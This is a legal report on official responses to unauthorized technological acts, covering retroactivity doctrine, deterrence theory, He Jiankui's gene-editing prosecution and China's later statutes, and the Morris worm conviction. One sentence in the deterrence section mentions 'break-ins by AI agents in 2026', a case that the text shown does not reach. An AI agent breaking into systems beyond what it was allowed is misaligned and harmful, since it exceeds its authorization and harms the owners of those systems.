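# Sanctions and retroactive rule-making after unauthorized technological acts

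## Kinds of official response, and what makes a rule retroactive

An unauthorized technological act is the use of a technology that affects other people, either without legally required permission or in a field where nobody had yet asked an authority to decide. Scientists, companies, programmers and farmers have committed such acts, and governments have responded very differently. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he edited the genes of human embryos that grew into living children. New Zealand's government legalized the spread of a rabbit-killing virus that farmers had released illegally.

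Most responses lie somewhere between those two. Authorities have done at least seven things after an unauthorized technological act:

- Prosecution under an old law. The state charges the actor with an offence that already existed, as American prosecutors did with the author of an early internet worm, whom a jury convicted in 1990.
- Civil fine. A regulator takes money from the actor without a criminal conviction. The satellite company Swarm Technologies paid one after launching without a licence.
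- Loss of funding or post. A funding agency withdraws grants, or an employer withdraws a position. Martin Cline, an American physician who attempted gene therapy without approval, lost both.
- Dropped investigation. Prosecutors examine the act and close the file without charges, which is how one inquiry into the spread of encryption software ended.
- New statute. A legislature creates an offence or a duty that the old law lacked.
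- National or state ban. A government forbids a whole activity on its territory, such as releasing sulphur from balloons to cool the climate.
- Regularization. The authorities make the illegal act, or its products, lawful after the fact.

One act can draw several of these. China imprisoned He under existing law and then wrote a new offence for whoever might come next.

### Four things that people call retroactive

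Suppose a company releases an engineered microbe in March, when no statute mentions engineered microbes. After an outcry, parliament makes such releases a crime in June. If a court then convicts the company for the March release, it punishes the company under a new law. If prosecutors instead charge the company under a pollution law from the 1970s, they stretch an old law to cover a new act. If the June statute covers only releases from June onwards, it is a reactive rule, meaning one that lawmakers make because of an act but that applies only to later conduct. Parliament could also decide that the microbe is useful and declare the March release lawful, which is called regularization.

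A retroactive rule changes the legal consequences of acts done before it was made. People complain of "retroactive" rules in all four situations, but the word fits only some of them. Punishing the company under the June statute is retroactive, and so is forgiving the company for the March release. A reactive rule is not retroactive, even when lawmakers obviously wrote it with one culprit in mind. Stretching the pollution law involves no new rule, at least formally. Regularization can also be partial, as when a government permits everyone to use the microbe from now on but leaves the March release illegal.

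### Why courts may not punish under a new law

The legality principle includes a ban on punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. Article 15 of the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) applies this ban to acts that were not offences under either national or international law, and also forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the act. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights has almost the same wording, and governments cannot suspend it even in war or another public emergency, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024).

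The US Constitution prohibits "ex post facto" (after the fact) laws. The standard account of what that means comes from Justice Samuel Chase's opinion in *Calder v. Bull* (1798). Connecticut's legislature had ordered a new court hearing on a dead man's will, and the relatives who lost the property as a result called the order an ex post facto law. Chase disagreed. He read the prohibition as covering laws that make an innocent act criminal after the fact, aggravate a crime already committed, increase its punishment, or relax the rules of evidence in order to convict. Under that reading, a law that upsets someone's property rights may be unjust, but it is not ex post facto.

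The usual defence of the principle is fair notice. Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone: if an act was lawful when a man did it, "it is impossible that the party could foresee" that it would become a crime. Chase also worried about vengeful legislatures. The British Parliament had passed bills condemning particular people for treasons that were not treason when they acted, sometimes on evidence that no court would have admitted. He attributed nearly all such bills to ambition, personal resentment and malice. The danger is real after a technological scandal, when one person has angered almost everyone and the criminal code contains no obvious offence.

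Both treaties allow punishment for acts that were already criminal under the general principles of law that nations recognize. This clause probably doesn't permit the retroactive punishment of someone who did something appalling with a new technology. The drafters of the European Convention added it to remove doubt about the validity of the prosecutions that followed the Second World War, and the European Court of Human Rights refuses to treat it as a general exception. The Court would not apply it even to war crimes committed in Bosnia in 1992 and 1993. International law can support a conviction more directly when the act was already an offence under a treaty or custom at the time, because the conviction is then not retroactive. The closest case to one about technology is a Dutch one, *Van Anraat*, in which the Court looked to the customary ban on using mustard gas in international conflicts,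 a very different matter from launching a satellite without a licence.

### How far an old law can stretch

A prosecutor who cannot use the June statute will look for an offence in the older code that fits the act. The legality principle is much more permissive about this. Courts may not extend an offence by analogy to the defendant's disadvantage, but they may clarify it case by case if the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it. A lack of precedents does not settle the matter, since every offence must have a first conviction. The first person whom German courts convicted under their genocide provision complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost.

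The case law offers little help to a defendant who works with a technology for a living, because the Court expects professionals to take special care and, if need be, to consult a lawyer. It held that a supermarket manager should have seen the risk of prosecution for selling products that counted as medicines, and it reached a similar view about the head of a food supplement company whose product contained a prohibited additive. It is not enough for a defendant to show that other people did the same and went free. When a legislature later rewrites an offence in more detail, it does not follow that the conduct was legal before, so a government that passes a new law after an incident does not concede that the old law had a gap.

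States have sometimes exceeded the limits on applying criminal law to earlier conduct. Lithuanian courts convicted a man of genocide for killings in 1953 under a 2003 code that counted political groups among the possible victims. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because international law in 1953 did not include political groups in its definition of genocide. Italy also lost a case over the offence of assisting a mafia-type organization from outside, because its courts had settled what that offence was only after the defendant acted. In technological cases, the main dispute is therefore often how far the older law extends, and the answer for the same act can differ between countries.

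### Why reactive rules and regularization are usually allowed

Everyone bound by a reactive rule has notice of it, so the legality principle doesn't prohibit it. The rule normally doesn't apply to the person who provoked it, unless their conduct continues after it takes effect. In *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic* (2015), the European Court allowed a conviction under a new offence to cover earlier acts as well, because the defendant had continued after the reform and the earlier acts were already punishable under the old law. Someone who keeps an experiment running after a ban takes effect faces a similar risk.

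Regularization is retroactive, but in the actor's favour. Chase saw "a great and apparent difference between making an unlawful act lawful" and making an innocent one criminal, and he counted pardons among the retroactive laws that can be just. The 1966 covenant adopted by the UN General Assembly goes further, requiring that offenders benefit if the law later provides a lighter penalty. The European Convention does not state this rule, but since 2009 the European Court has interpreted the Convention as requiring courts to apply the most lenient law in force between the act and the final judgment.

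Legalizing an act does not always clear people who committed it earlier. A Danish court convicted a man of entering a conflict zone while entry was prohibited, though the government had lifted the prohibition by the time of the judgment. The European Court accepted the conviction because the prohibition had been lifted in response to changed conditions in the zone, which had no bearing on his guilt. The same reasoning would seem to apply when a government legalizes an organism only because it has spread too far to recall.

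### Where civil penalties fall

Many official responses to unauthorized acts fall outside criminal punishment, where the ban on retroactivity is weaker. Courts differ on exactly where the ban stops applying.

The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself whether a measure is a penalty under Article 7. It considers whether the measure followed a criminal conviction, its aim, its classification in national law, the procedure that produced it and its severity. Under this test, an Italian administrative fine equal to the full value of an illegal building was a penalty, and so was a Greek fine for market manipulation. The removal of an insolvency liquidator's licence, a disciplinary suspension from professional sport and the suspension of a civil servant's pension rights were not. A lifelong ban on practising an occupation was a penalty when a criminal court imposed it as part of a sentence.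 Article 7 can therefore protect one person who loses a career but not another who loses the same one.

American judges give more weight to what the legislature intended. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court let Alaska put people on a public register of sex offenders even though they were convicted before the register existed. Judges owe a legislature's civil purpose "considerable deference", according to Justia's *Ex Post Facto Laws*, and a challenger needs "the clearest proof" to overcome it. In *Ellingburg*, a bank robber owed $7,567.25 in restitution under an act that Congress passed after his crime. All nine justices agreed that the restitution was criminal punishment, chiefly because the statute calls it a penalty and makes it part of a criminal sentence.

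Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thinks that this approach gives legislatures too much freedom. He argues that under the present tests, a legislature might be able to impose a retroactive $10,000 fine for drinking coffee by calling the fine civil. He would extend the ban to any coercive penalty that the state imposes for a public wrong, including agencies' fines. Only these two justices hold that view. For now, US law gives people less protection against a regulator's retroactive fine than against a retroactive prison term, and a court would be even less likely to consider a withdrawn grant punishment.

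### What a sanction is for

A court can punish He Jiankui because he deserves it, to keep him away from embryos, or to deter him or others from similar acts. Desert depends on harm and blame, so a sentence can be deserved even if it deters nobody. Incapacitation takes away the offender's ability to repeat the act. Prison does this for as long as the sentence lasts, and the loss of a laboratory or licence can do it without legally being a punishment. Deterrence works through fear of the sanction. Specific deterrence discourages the punished actor from repeating the act, and general deterrence discourages other people from doing the same.

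The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. A person commits an offence, Becker assumes, if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write $Y$ for the person's income if the offence goes unpunished, $p$ for the probability of conviction, $f$ for the money equivalent of the punishment and $U$ for the person's utility function. The expected utility of offending is then

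$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y).$$

A sanction deters someone indifferent to risk if its probability times its size, $p \times f$, is greater than the gain over the best lawful alternative. Take a launch that would earn a company $100,000 more than waiting for a licence. With a 10% chance of a $600,000 fine, the expected sanction is $60,000 and the company launches. If the chance doubles to 20%, the expected sanction is $120,000 and the company waits. Doubling the fine to $1.2 million instead, at the original 10% chance, has the same effect.

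A sanction's certainty is its probability, and its severity is its size. In Becker's model, raising either by the same percentage has the same effect only on people who are neutral about risk. People who like risk respond more to certainty, and people who dislike it respond more to severity. Becker cites early studies of seven American felonies in which certainty usually had the larger effect, and later empirical research on deterrence mostly agrees. Becker's formula does not include speed, or how promptly the sanction follows the act, though a fine due in ten years costs less than the same fine due next month.

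In Becker's model, $Y$ includes "psychic" income as well as money, so a person who expects to cure a disease or cool the planet may perceive a gain that no realistic fine would outweigh. The certainty of punishment depends on whether a law applies as well as on detection. Some of these actors announced what they had done, which made detection trivial, but it remained quite unclear whether any law applied. Under the legality principle, a government cannot resolve that doubt by criminalizing the act afterward. Regularization also weakens deterrence, because each time a government forgives an illegal release, the next person has reason to expect a smaller sanction.

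It is harder to establish whether real actors reason like this. The following sections cover acts ranging from embryo editing to break-ins by AI agents in 2026. This report includes them because each drew an official reaction that is on record, and because in most of these fields other people later faced a similar choice. These cases cannot yield a rate at which sanctions succeed, because they are a selection of known acts. They omit releases that nobody noticed and plans that scientists gave up because they might go to prison.

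## He Jiankui: prison for gene-edited babies, then a new criminal statute

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced on 26 November 2018 that twin girls had been born to a Chinese couple from embryos his team had edited. The team used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen place, to edit CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV. An edit made this early can reach the egg or sperm cells, so the girls might pass it on to their children.

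The official reaction changed within days. The state-run *People's Daily* first called the experiment a "historic breakthrough", according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Gene-Editing Scientist He Jiankui Jailed for 3 Years*. Scientists in China and abroad then condemned it, and Shenzhen's medical ethics authorities said they had never received an application for the research. On 29 November the Ministry of Science and Technology suspended He's work. Investigators from Guangdong province and Shenzhen city released their findings on 21 January 2019, and the university dismissed him the same day.

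*Making sense of it all*, an article on the ethics of the case, reprints those findings as the state news agency Xinhua reported them. He Jiankui began assembling a team in June 2016, deliberately evaded supervision and used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests in the couples' place.

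### The sentences

The Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen tried He and two colleagues behind closed doors, citing the privacy of the people involved. It announced its judgment on 30 December 2019 before an audience that included relatives, legislators and journalists. All three men had pleaded guilty.

| Defendant | Part in the project | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | Led it | 3 years | 3 million yuan (about $430,000) |
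| Zhang Renli | Hospital researcher who injected embryos | 2 years | 1 million yuan |
| Qin Jinzhou | Embryologist, first author of the draft paper | 18 months, suspended for 2 years | 500,000 yuan |

Scientific American's *CRISPR Babies Scientist Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* reports that Zhang's sentence was suspended as well as Qin's. That is probably a mistake, since Radio Free Asia's *China Jails Scientist Who Gene-Edited Babies, Two Medical Researchers*, which draws on the Supreme People's Court's website, reports a suspended sentence only for Qin.

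The National Health Commission also banned the three for life from human assisted reproduction, and the Ministry of Science and Technology barred them from using public research money. Martin Cline's punishment in the United States had consisted only of professional losses like these.

Few other people in China seem to have faced serious consequences. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) points out that the draft paper on the twins had ten authors, and that the court apparently singled out the leader and the two men who had handled the embryos. Chen Bingzhong, a former director of the China Institute of Health Education, told Radio Free Asia that He's employer had long known about the project and should also face sanctions. Chen also thought thirteen years would have been a better sentence than three.

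### How embryo editing became illegal medical practice

The court convicted the three of illegal medical practice under Article 336 of China's Criminal Law. A person commits this offence by practising medicine without a doctor's licence in serious circumstances. The basic offence carries up to three years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years if the offender seriously damages a patient's health, and higher still if a patient dies.

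None of the three defendants had a medical licence, so the lack of a licence was easy to prove. To show that they had practised medicine, the court described the project as gene editing together with "reproductive medical activities". Doctors transferred the edited embryos to two women through ordinary fertility procedures, and three children were born. Chinese authorities first acknowledged the third child in the judgment. The Chinese bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu, commenting on the verdict in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*, accept that a clinical trial can count as a medical activity under Article 336.

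The court found the offence serious because the defendants had broken national rules and disrupted what it called the order of medical management. It said they had knowingly applied an unproven technique to human reproduction in pursuit of fame and profit. He Jiankui received three years in prison, the maximum for the basic offence. The court evidently did not find that he had seriously damaged a patient's health.

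Forgery is not part of the offence, but the forged ethics papers were strong evidence that He knew no proper committee had approved the project. They also help to explain why the doctors who implanted the embryos did not stand trial with him. The court found that those doctors did not know what they were implanting, which left responsibility with the people who had deceived them. Lei and Qiu add that He paid each couple 280,000 yuan, about $40,000, to keep the experiment secret. In their view, the payment and the lack of disclosure made the couples' consent invalid.

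### Why lawyers had doubted that any crime fitted

Chinese rules plainly prohibited what He did. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018), written before the prosecution, identified two relevant documents. Ethics guidelines from 2003 allowed researchers to modify human embryos and keep them for up to 14 days, but Article 6 forbade implanting them. The health ministry's 2001 measures on assisted reproduction required clinics to follow technical standards that prohibited genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction.

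The guidelines contained no penalties. The 2001 measures allowed a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) for a medical institution and administrative punishment for the people responsible. They also mentioned prosecution under the Criminal Law, but that law did not specifically make it a crime to produce gene-edited babies. One Chinese lawyer suggested charges of illegal medical practice or endangering public safety. Other scholars considered forgery or fraud, according to *The first case of human genome editing*, a study of the criminal-law options.

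Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* reports that many legal experts regarded the eventual conviction as an overinterpretation of the law. Prosecutors had mostly used the offence against people who sold dangerous procedures, and the experts doubted that editing an embryo was a medical service. They also questioned whether largely theoretical risks could count as serious consequences. Julian Hitchcock, a British lawyer who specializes in genome editing, told Chemistry World that the verdict implied wide discretion for a court "hardly independent of government".

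### A fair application or a stretched one

The European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over China, but its two criteria for applying an old offence to new conduct are useful for assessing this case: the result must be consistent with the essence of the offence and reasonably foreseeable.

The prosecution had a decent argument on the substance. Laws against unlicensed medicine are meant to protect patients from people who aren't authorized to treat them. He Jiankui had no licence and recruited couples with the promise of a medical benefit. His project put embryos into women's bodies, and calling it research doesn't change what happened to the women and the children.

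It is harder to say whether He could have foreseen his punishment. The forged papers and substituted blood samples leave little doubt that he knew the project was forbidden. But the rules set a 30,000-yuan fine for the clinic, and someone reading them would not necessarily have foreseen He's sentence of three years in prison and a fine a hundred times as large. Still, a careful lawyer in 2017 would probably have warned him about Article 336, because the 2001 measures mentioned criminal liability and a lawyer named the article as a possible charge within days of the announcement.

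The objection about theoretical risks seems weaker than it first appears, because the basic offence requires serious circumstances, a broader idea than injury. Deceiving doctors to start two pregnancies with edited embryos could reasonably qualify. A better objection is that the charge depended on the lack of a medical licence. A qualified doctor who had edited the same embryos would have broken the same ethical rules and exposed the children to the same risks, yet would not obviously have committed this crime. Lei and Qiu thought it "ridiculous" that such a scandal had become a case of illegal medical practice, though they agreed the defendants were guilty of it.

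The same two authors suggested that the court may have been trying to fill a legal gap by listing ethical and administrative violations that were not crimes, and they praised it for this. The legality principle forbids courts to fill such gaps. China's version, Article 3 of the Criminal Law, allows courts to convict only for acts that the law expressly makes criminal. The court stayed within the offence if it used the violations to show that the unlicensed medical practice was serious, but not if it punished them for their own sake. The public cannot tell which it did, because the trial was closed, the defendants pleaded guilty and the court released no interpretation beyond the official news reports. On the public facts, the conviction looks like a stretch that an ordinary reading of Article 336 can support, and the procedure seems more open to criticism than the choice of charge.

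The sentence was fairly light by foreign standards. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, cites maximum sentences of 10 years in the United Kingdom and 20 in France for similar conduct, and notes that Chinese law treats a term of three years or less as a misdemeanour.

### The new offence, and why it could not reach He

China's legislature first responded in the Civil Code, adopted on 28 May 2020. Article 1009, which sets no penalty, requires medical and scientific research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and state regulations. According to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, it also says such research must not endanger health, offend ethics or harm the public interest.

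The legislature's standing committee adopted the criminal statute on 26 December 2020 as part of Amendment XI to the Criminal Law, which took effect on 1 March 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*. The amendment added Article 336-1, which covers implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo into a person or an animal, or a gene-edited or cloned animal embryo into a person. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison and especially serious ones three to seven, with a fine in either case.

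Article 336-1 does not mention the offender's licence, so both doctors and biophysicists can commit the crime. It criminalizes implantation, so it does not cover laboratory work alone. Morrison Foerster's *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations* describes the draft as covering only implantation "in violation of relevant State regulations". Legislators dropped that condition from the final text, so an official permit would not provide an obvious defence, though a court might decide that an approved trial was not serious enough to be a crime.

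Article 336-1 was a response to He Jiankui's case, but it was not applied to him retroactively. His recruitment and experiments ended in November 2018, and the court sentenced him about fourteen months before the new crime took effect. Even if his trial had continued after that, Article 12 of the Criminal Law would have protected him, because it applies the law in force at the time of the act unless a later law is more lenient. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* is therefore wrong in its line "Retrospective legislation justifies the jailing of He Jiankui".

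For researchers after He, the new statute raised the maximum prison term for an unlicensed experiment that injures nobody from three years to seven. It probably increased the certainty of punishment more than the severity, because a researcher before 2021 could hope that no crime applied, and implanting an edited embryo in China is now clearly a crime.

### Ethics rules from 2023 to 2026

The criminal law applies only after an implantation. Chinese ministries have tried to block projects earlier, through rules for hospitals and ethics committees. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) traces most of these rules.

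In February 2023 the National Health Commission and three other bodies issued revised measures for the ethical review of research involving people. The 2016 version had covered only biomedical research. The new measures extended to the life sciences more broadly and spelled out administrative penalties for violations, as South China Morning Post's *China's new bioethics guideline 'most comprehensive' since He Jiankui gene-edited baby scandal* reports. In September the science ministry issued provisional measures for ethical review across science and technology.

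A national ethics subcommittee then wrote guidelines specifically for human genome editing, dated 8 July 2024. They call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not permitted", as translated in Genetic Literacy Project's *'Irresponsible': China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024), but they do not themselves create a crime. They allow for such research in future if scientists solve the safety problems and society broadly agrees. Zou and colleagues read the guidelines as more supportive of innovation than earlier Chinese policy.

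The most detailed rules are in a national regulation on testing new biomedical technologies in patients and bringing them into medical use. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it as Order No. 818 on 28 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. Article 8(3) defines clinical research to include editing embryos and then implanting them. Article 9 prohibits clinical research on any technology that the law bans or that raises significant ethical issues. This prohibition currently covers heritable editing.

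Several other articles would obstruct a project run as He ran his:

- Under Article 11, only a top-grade hospital with its own academic and ethics committees may conduct such research.
- Article 13 requires the lead investigator to be a practising physician with a senior title, whose main place of practice is that hospital. He was neither a physician nor on a hospital's staff.
- Articles 14 and 15 require approval by both committees and a filing with the national health authority within five working days.
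- Article 17 obliges that authority to publish details of each filed project, and to stop any project in which its evaluators find major technical or ethical risks.
- Article 21 reserves procedures on participants for qualified health professionals.

A determined researcher could still forge the approvals, but would now have to get them into a national register as well as fool a few doctors, or leave the work conspicuously missing from the register. Registration deters by denial, making the act harder to carry out, whereas Article 336-1 relies on the threat of punishment afterwards.

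Enforcement remains the weak point. Zou and colleagues describe overlapping agencies with no clear leader and note that the 2001 reproduction measures had not been revised in more than twenty years. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, adds that investigators struggle to collect evidence about such specialized experiments and that criminal law and ethical review are poorly connected.

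A recent case supports their concern. A six-year-old girl died in China in 2025 after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life. The lead researcher, the neuroscientist Zilong Qiu, left her death out of a paper in *Nature*. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that the hospital paid a modest fine to a local health authority after the death, and that Qiu faced no public sanction at the time. The journal *Science* and the website Retraction Watch exposed the death in July 2026, and state media reported Qiu's dismissal that November. Article 336-1 did not apply because the treatment did not edit embryos, but He's three years in prison had evidently not persuaded everyone in the wider field of gene editing to disclose what went wrong.

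### Foreign collaborators

The Guangdong investigators mentioned "foreign personnel" on He's team, but the court convicted only the three Chinese researchers. The best-known foreigner was Michael Deem, a bioengineer at Rice University in Texas who had supervised He's doctorate. Deem told the Associated Press in 2018 that he had been in China when some participants gave their consent. His lawyers later denied that he had done any research on human subjects.

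Rice opened an investigation in November 2018. Deem later left the university, which has not made its findings public. Stanford University, where He had also trained, reviewed several of its researchers' contacts with him and cleared the researchers in 2019. These outcomes suggest that a foreign scientist who advises such a project from abroad risks their reputation and perhaps their job, but faces little risk of prison.

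### What He did after prison

He Jiankui left prison in April 2022. Hong Kong granted him a work visa in February 2023 but soon revoked it, after its immigration department began a criminal investigation into false statements in his application, according to the *He Jiankui* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. BioEdge reported that by 2024 he was running a new laboratory and recruiting patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, for work on gene therapy. Such therapy aims to treat existing patients rather than change their descendants.

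In June 2023, He Jiankui posted a proposal to test a mutation that might protect against Alzheimer's disease, first in mouse embryos and then in human embryos that could not develop into babies. He wrote that nobody would implant a human embryo and that the work would need a government permit and ethical approval.

He Jiankui has kept the same ambition but dropped the forbidden step and promised to get permission first, which is roughly what successful specific deterrence would look like. But the lifetime ban would explain the change equally well. Every fertility clinic in China must turn him away and every regulator knows his name, so he has little opportunity to repeat the offence whether or not he fears another sentence. The publicity may have mattered more than the prison term in preventing another offence.

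### Denis Rebrikov's plan in Russia

In 2019, while He's case was still unresolved, the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed to implant edited embryos himself. Rebrikov suggested correcting a gene that causes inherited deafness, and argued that the parents should decide, not other scientists. According to Zou and colleagues, he did not carry out the experiment because he did not get approval from the Russian authorities.

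By then, He Jiankui had lost his job and was under criminal investigation, and almost every scientist who spoke publicly about his experiment had condemned it. Rebrikov still announced a similar aim. However, the court had not yet sentenced He, so the episode doesn't show whether a prison term would have deterred Rebrikov. Rebrikov also asked for approval before acting, which allowed officials to stop him by withholding it. What happened to He may have encouraged Rebrikov to ask first, or Rebrikov may have been inclined to ask anyway.

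### The companies of 2025 and 2026

The next attempts came from American start-ups. In June 2025, Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* reported that Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company then about eighteen months old, was raising money to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease or produce desirable traits. In August, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, which she later renamed Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to say publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. A third company, Preventive, had similar ambitions, according to Undark (2026).

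Tie knew He's story unusually well. She had publicly announced an apparent marriage to him and then a breakup, as Cross (2026) recounts in *Q&A*. She told NPR that her company would do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what Tie called a conflict between its founders. She immediately started Origin Genomics, which promised at its launch to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board.

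The companies offer mixed evidence on general deterrence. He's punishment clearly did not deter everyone from the goal, since founders and investors were openly pursuing it within seven years. But they have all chosen a different approach from his. They publicize their plans, begin with laboratory work and, in Origin's case, promise outside review. The prospect of prison may have contributed, but Chinese criminal law poses little threat to a company in New York. A start-up that needs investors, laboratory partners and eventually customers also has commercial reasons to avoid forging documents.

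These companies also have little to gain by breaking American law now if they expect permission in a few years. A clinical trial needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration, which has approved none for heritable editing. NPR noted that some observers expected the Trump administration to loosen the rules, given its deregulatory stance and its support for fertility treatment.

### Calls for a moratorium

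In 2019, several prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. In May 2025, three organizations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium: the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy. Their members treat patients with edits that are not inherited, and would suffer if another scandal discredited the whole field.

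Neither call had legal force, and Tie announced her first company about three months after the second call. A moratorium can still deter people whose help a project needs, because an embryologist who joins the project risks being shut out by colleagues. This pressure does not affect everyone equally. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, a well-known embryo researcher who had defended the potential of heritable editing in 2019, publicly supported Manhattan Genomics, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

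### The position in late 2026

American scientists reported in June 2026 that they had edited human embryos with a more precise technique than He Jiankui used, according to Dattaro's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* (2026). They did not intend the embryos for pregnancy. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) identifies the technique as base editing, which often works better than earlier forms of CRISPR.

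In September, Origin Genomics was testing its own method on cells. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that the company hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Tie argued her case in an opinion paper in *Trends in Genetics* the same month.

Nobody is publicly known to have repeated He's act in the eight years since he announced it. Others may have feared his punishment, but for most of that time the method was also too unreliable to attract a cautious doctor, and no country allowed its use. Better editing removes the problem of reliability, and the United States could change its rules to allow the procedure. It would then be easier to tell how much the prison sentence had deterred others.

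## Two computer worms: a conviction in 1990 and a case with no applicable law in 2000

He Jiankui's prosecutors had to stretch an offence that legislators had written for other conduct. Two cases involving computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, show what happens when a suitable law already exists and when none does. In 1988, a graduate student's worm disabled part of the early internet. The United States had passed a law against damaging computers two years earlier, and a jury convicted the student. In 2000, a worm from Manila spread around the world. The Philippines had no law on computer crime, and prosecutors dropped the charges against their suspect.

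### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University, released his worm from a computer at MIT to hide its connection with Cornell. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, and he designed the worm to spread widely while taking up little of any computer's time. But he badly underestimated how often it would copy itself, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

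Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the clogged network delayed it until it was of little use. Another friend called *The New York Times* anonymously to say that the worm was a harmless experiment gone wrong. *The Morris Worm* recounts that this friend accidentally referred to Morris by his initials, RTM, which was enough for the newspaper to identify him.

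In April 1989, before the courts acted, a Cornell University commission concluded that Morris had worked alone and had shown reckless disregard for the probable consequences. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* reports that the commission rejected some people's praise of him for exposing security flaws, because the flaws were already well known. It compared the release to driving a golf cart through most of the houses in a neighbourhood on a rainy day. However, it did not regard the worm as the act of a criminal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*.

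The university then suspended Morris, before anyone had charged him with anything. In *Cornell Suspends Computer Student*, a Cornell official described the suspension as an academic decision, entirely separate from anything the legal authorities might do.

Some Justice Department officials wanted a felony charge to deter others, but the department worried about proving what Morris had intended. It eventually charged him with a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress had passed the law's first version in 1984, mainly to protect classified information, financial records and government computers. In 1986 it added an offence of damaging computers through unauthorized access, and Morris was the first person a jury convicted of it. He could have received five years in prison, but in May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and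 a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

If Morris had released the worm three years earlier, prosecutors might have struggled to find a charge. Legislators had written traditional criminal damage laws to protect physical property, and the worm damaged none.

### What the government had to prove

Morris's appeal was mostly about the intent element, the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove. The 1986 provision punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" a "federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents its use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Federal interest computers included government and bank computers, and computers in different states used in the same offence. Morris had plainly meant his worm to enter other people's computers, but he had tried to keep it from overloading them.

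The Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. The government had to prove that Morris intended to gain unauthorized access, but not that he intended to prevent anyone from using the computers or to cause a loss. It still had to show that his access had caused the damage and a sufficient loss.

The government had argued that a comma after "authorization" settled the question by separating the access from the damage. The judges did not find the comma decisive, so they examined how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 version used the word "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the harm. In 1986 Congress replaced it with a single "intentionally", placed next to the access. The judges inferred that Congress had dropped the mental-state requirement for the harm. They also noted that the Senate Judiciary Committee had chosen the stricter word to protect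 people who enter someone else's files by mistake, a concern that has little to do with what happens after entry.

Morris responded to the argument about repetition that other offences in the act mentioned the offender's state of mind twice because each required two different states of mind. The espionage offence, for example, required both knowing access and an intent or reason to believe that the information would injure the United States. When Congress needed only one state of mind, he argued, it could write the word once and mean it to apply to the whole provision. The court found this explanation plausible for the other offences, but it did not fit the 1984 version, in which Congress had written the same word twice.

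The legislative record also gave Morris some support. The Senate report described the provision as a penalty for people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House report called it a "malicious damage" felony. The court dismissed these passages as isolated language, which is probably the least satisfying part of its reasoning, since someone who crashes a computer through a miscalculation is hardly malicious. The comparison with the 1984 text is stronger evidence because Congress voted on that text but not on the reports.

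Morris's other main argument was that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, which the provision did not cover. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and could lawfully send mail to other computers on the network. The court replied that permission to use some computers did not protect him when he broke into others. He had used flaws in the mail software to get into computers, without sending or reading any mail, and the worm had guessed passwords on computers where he had no account.

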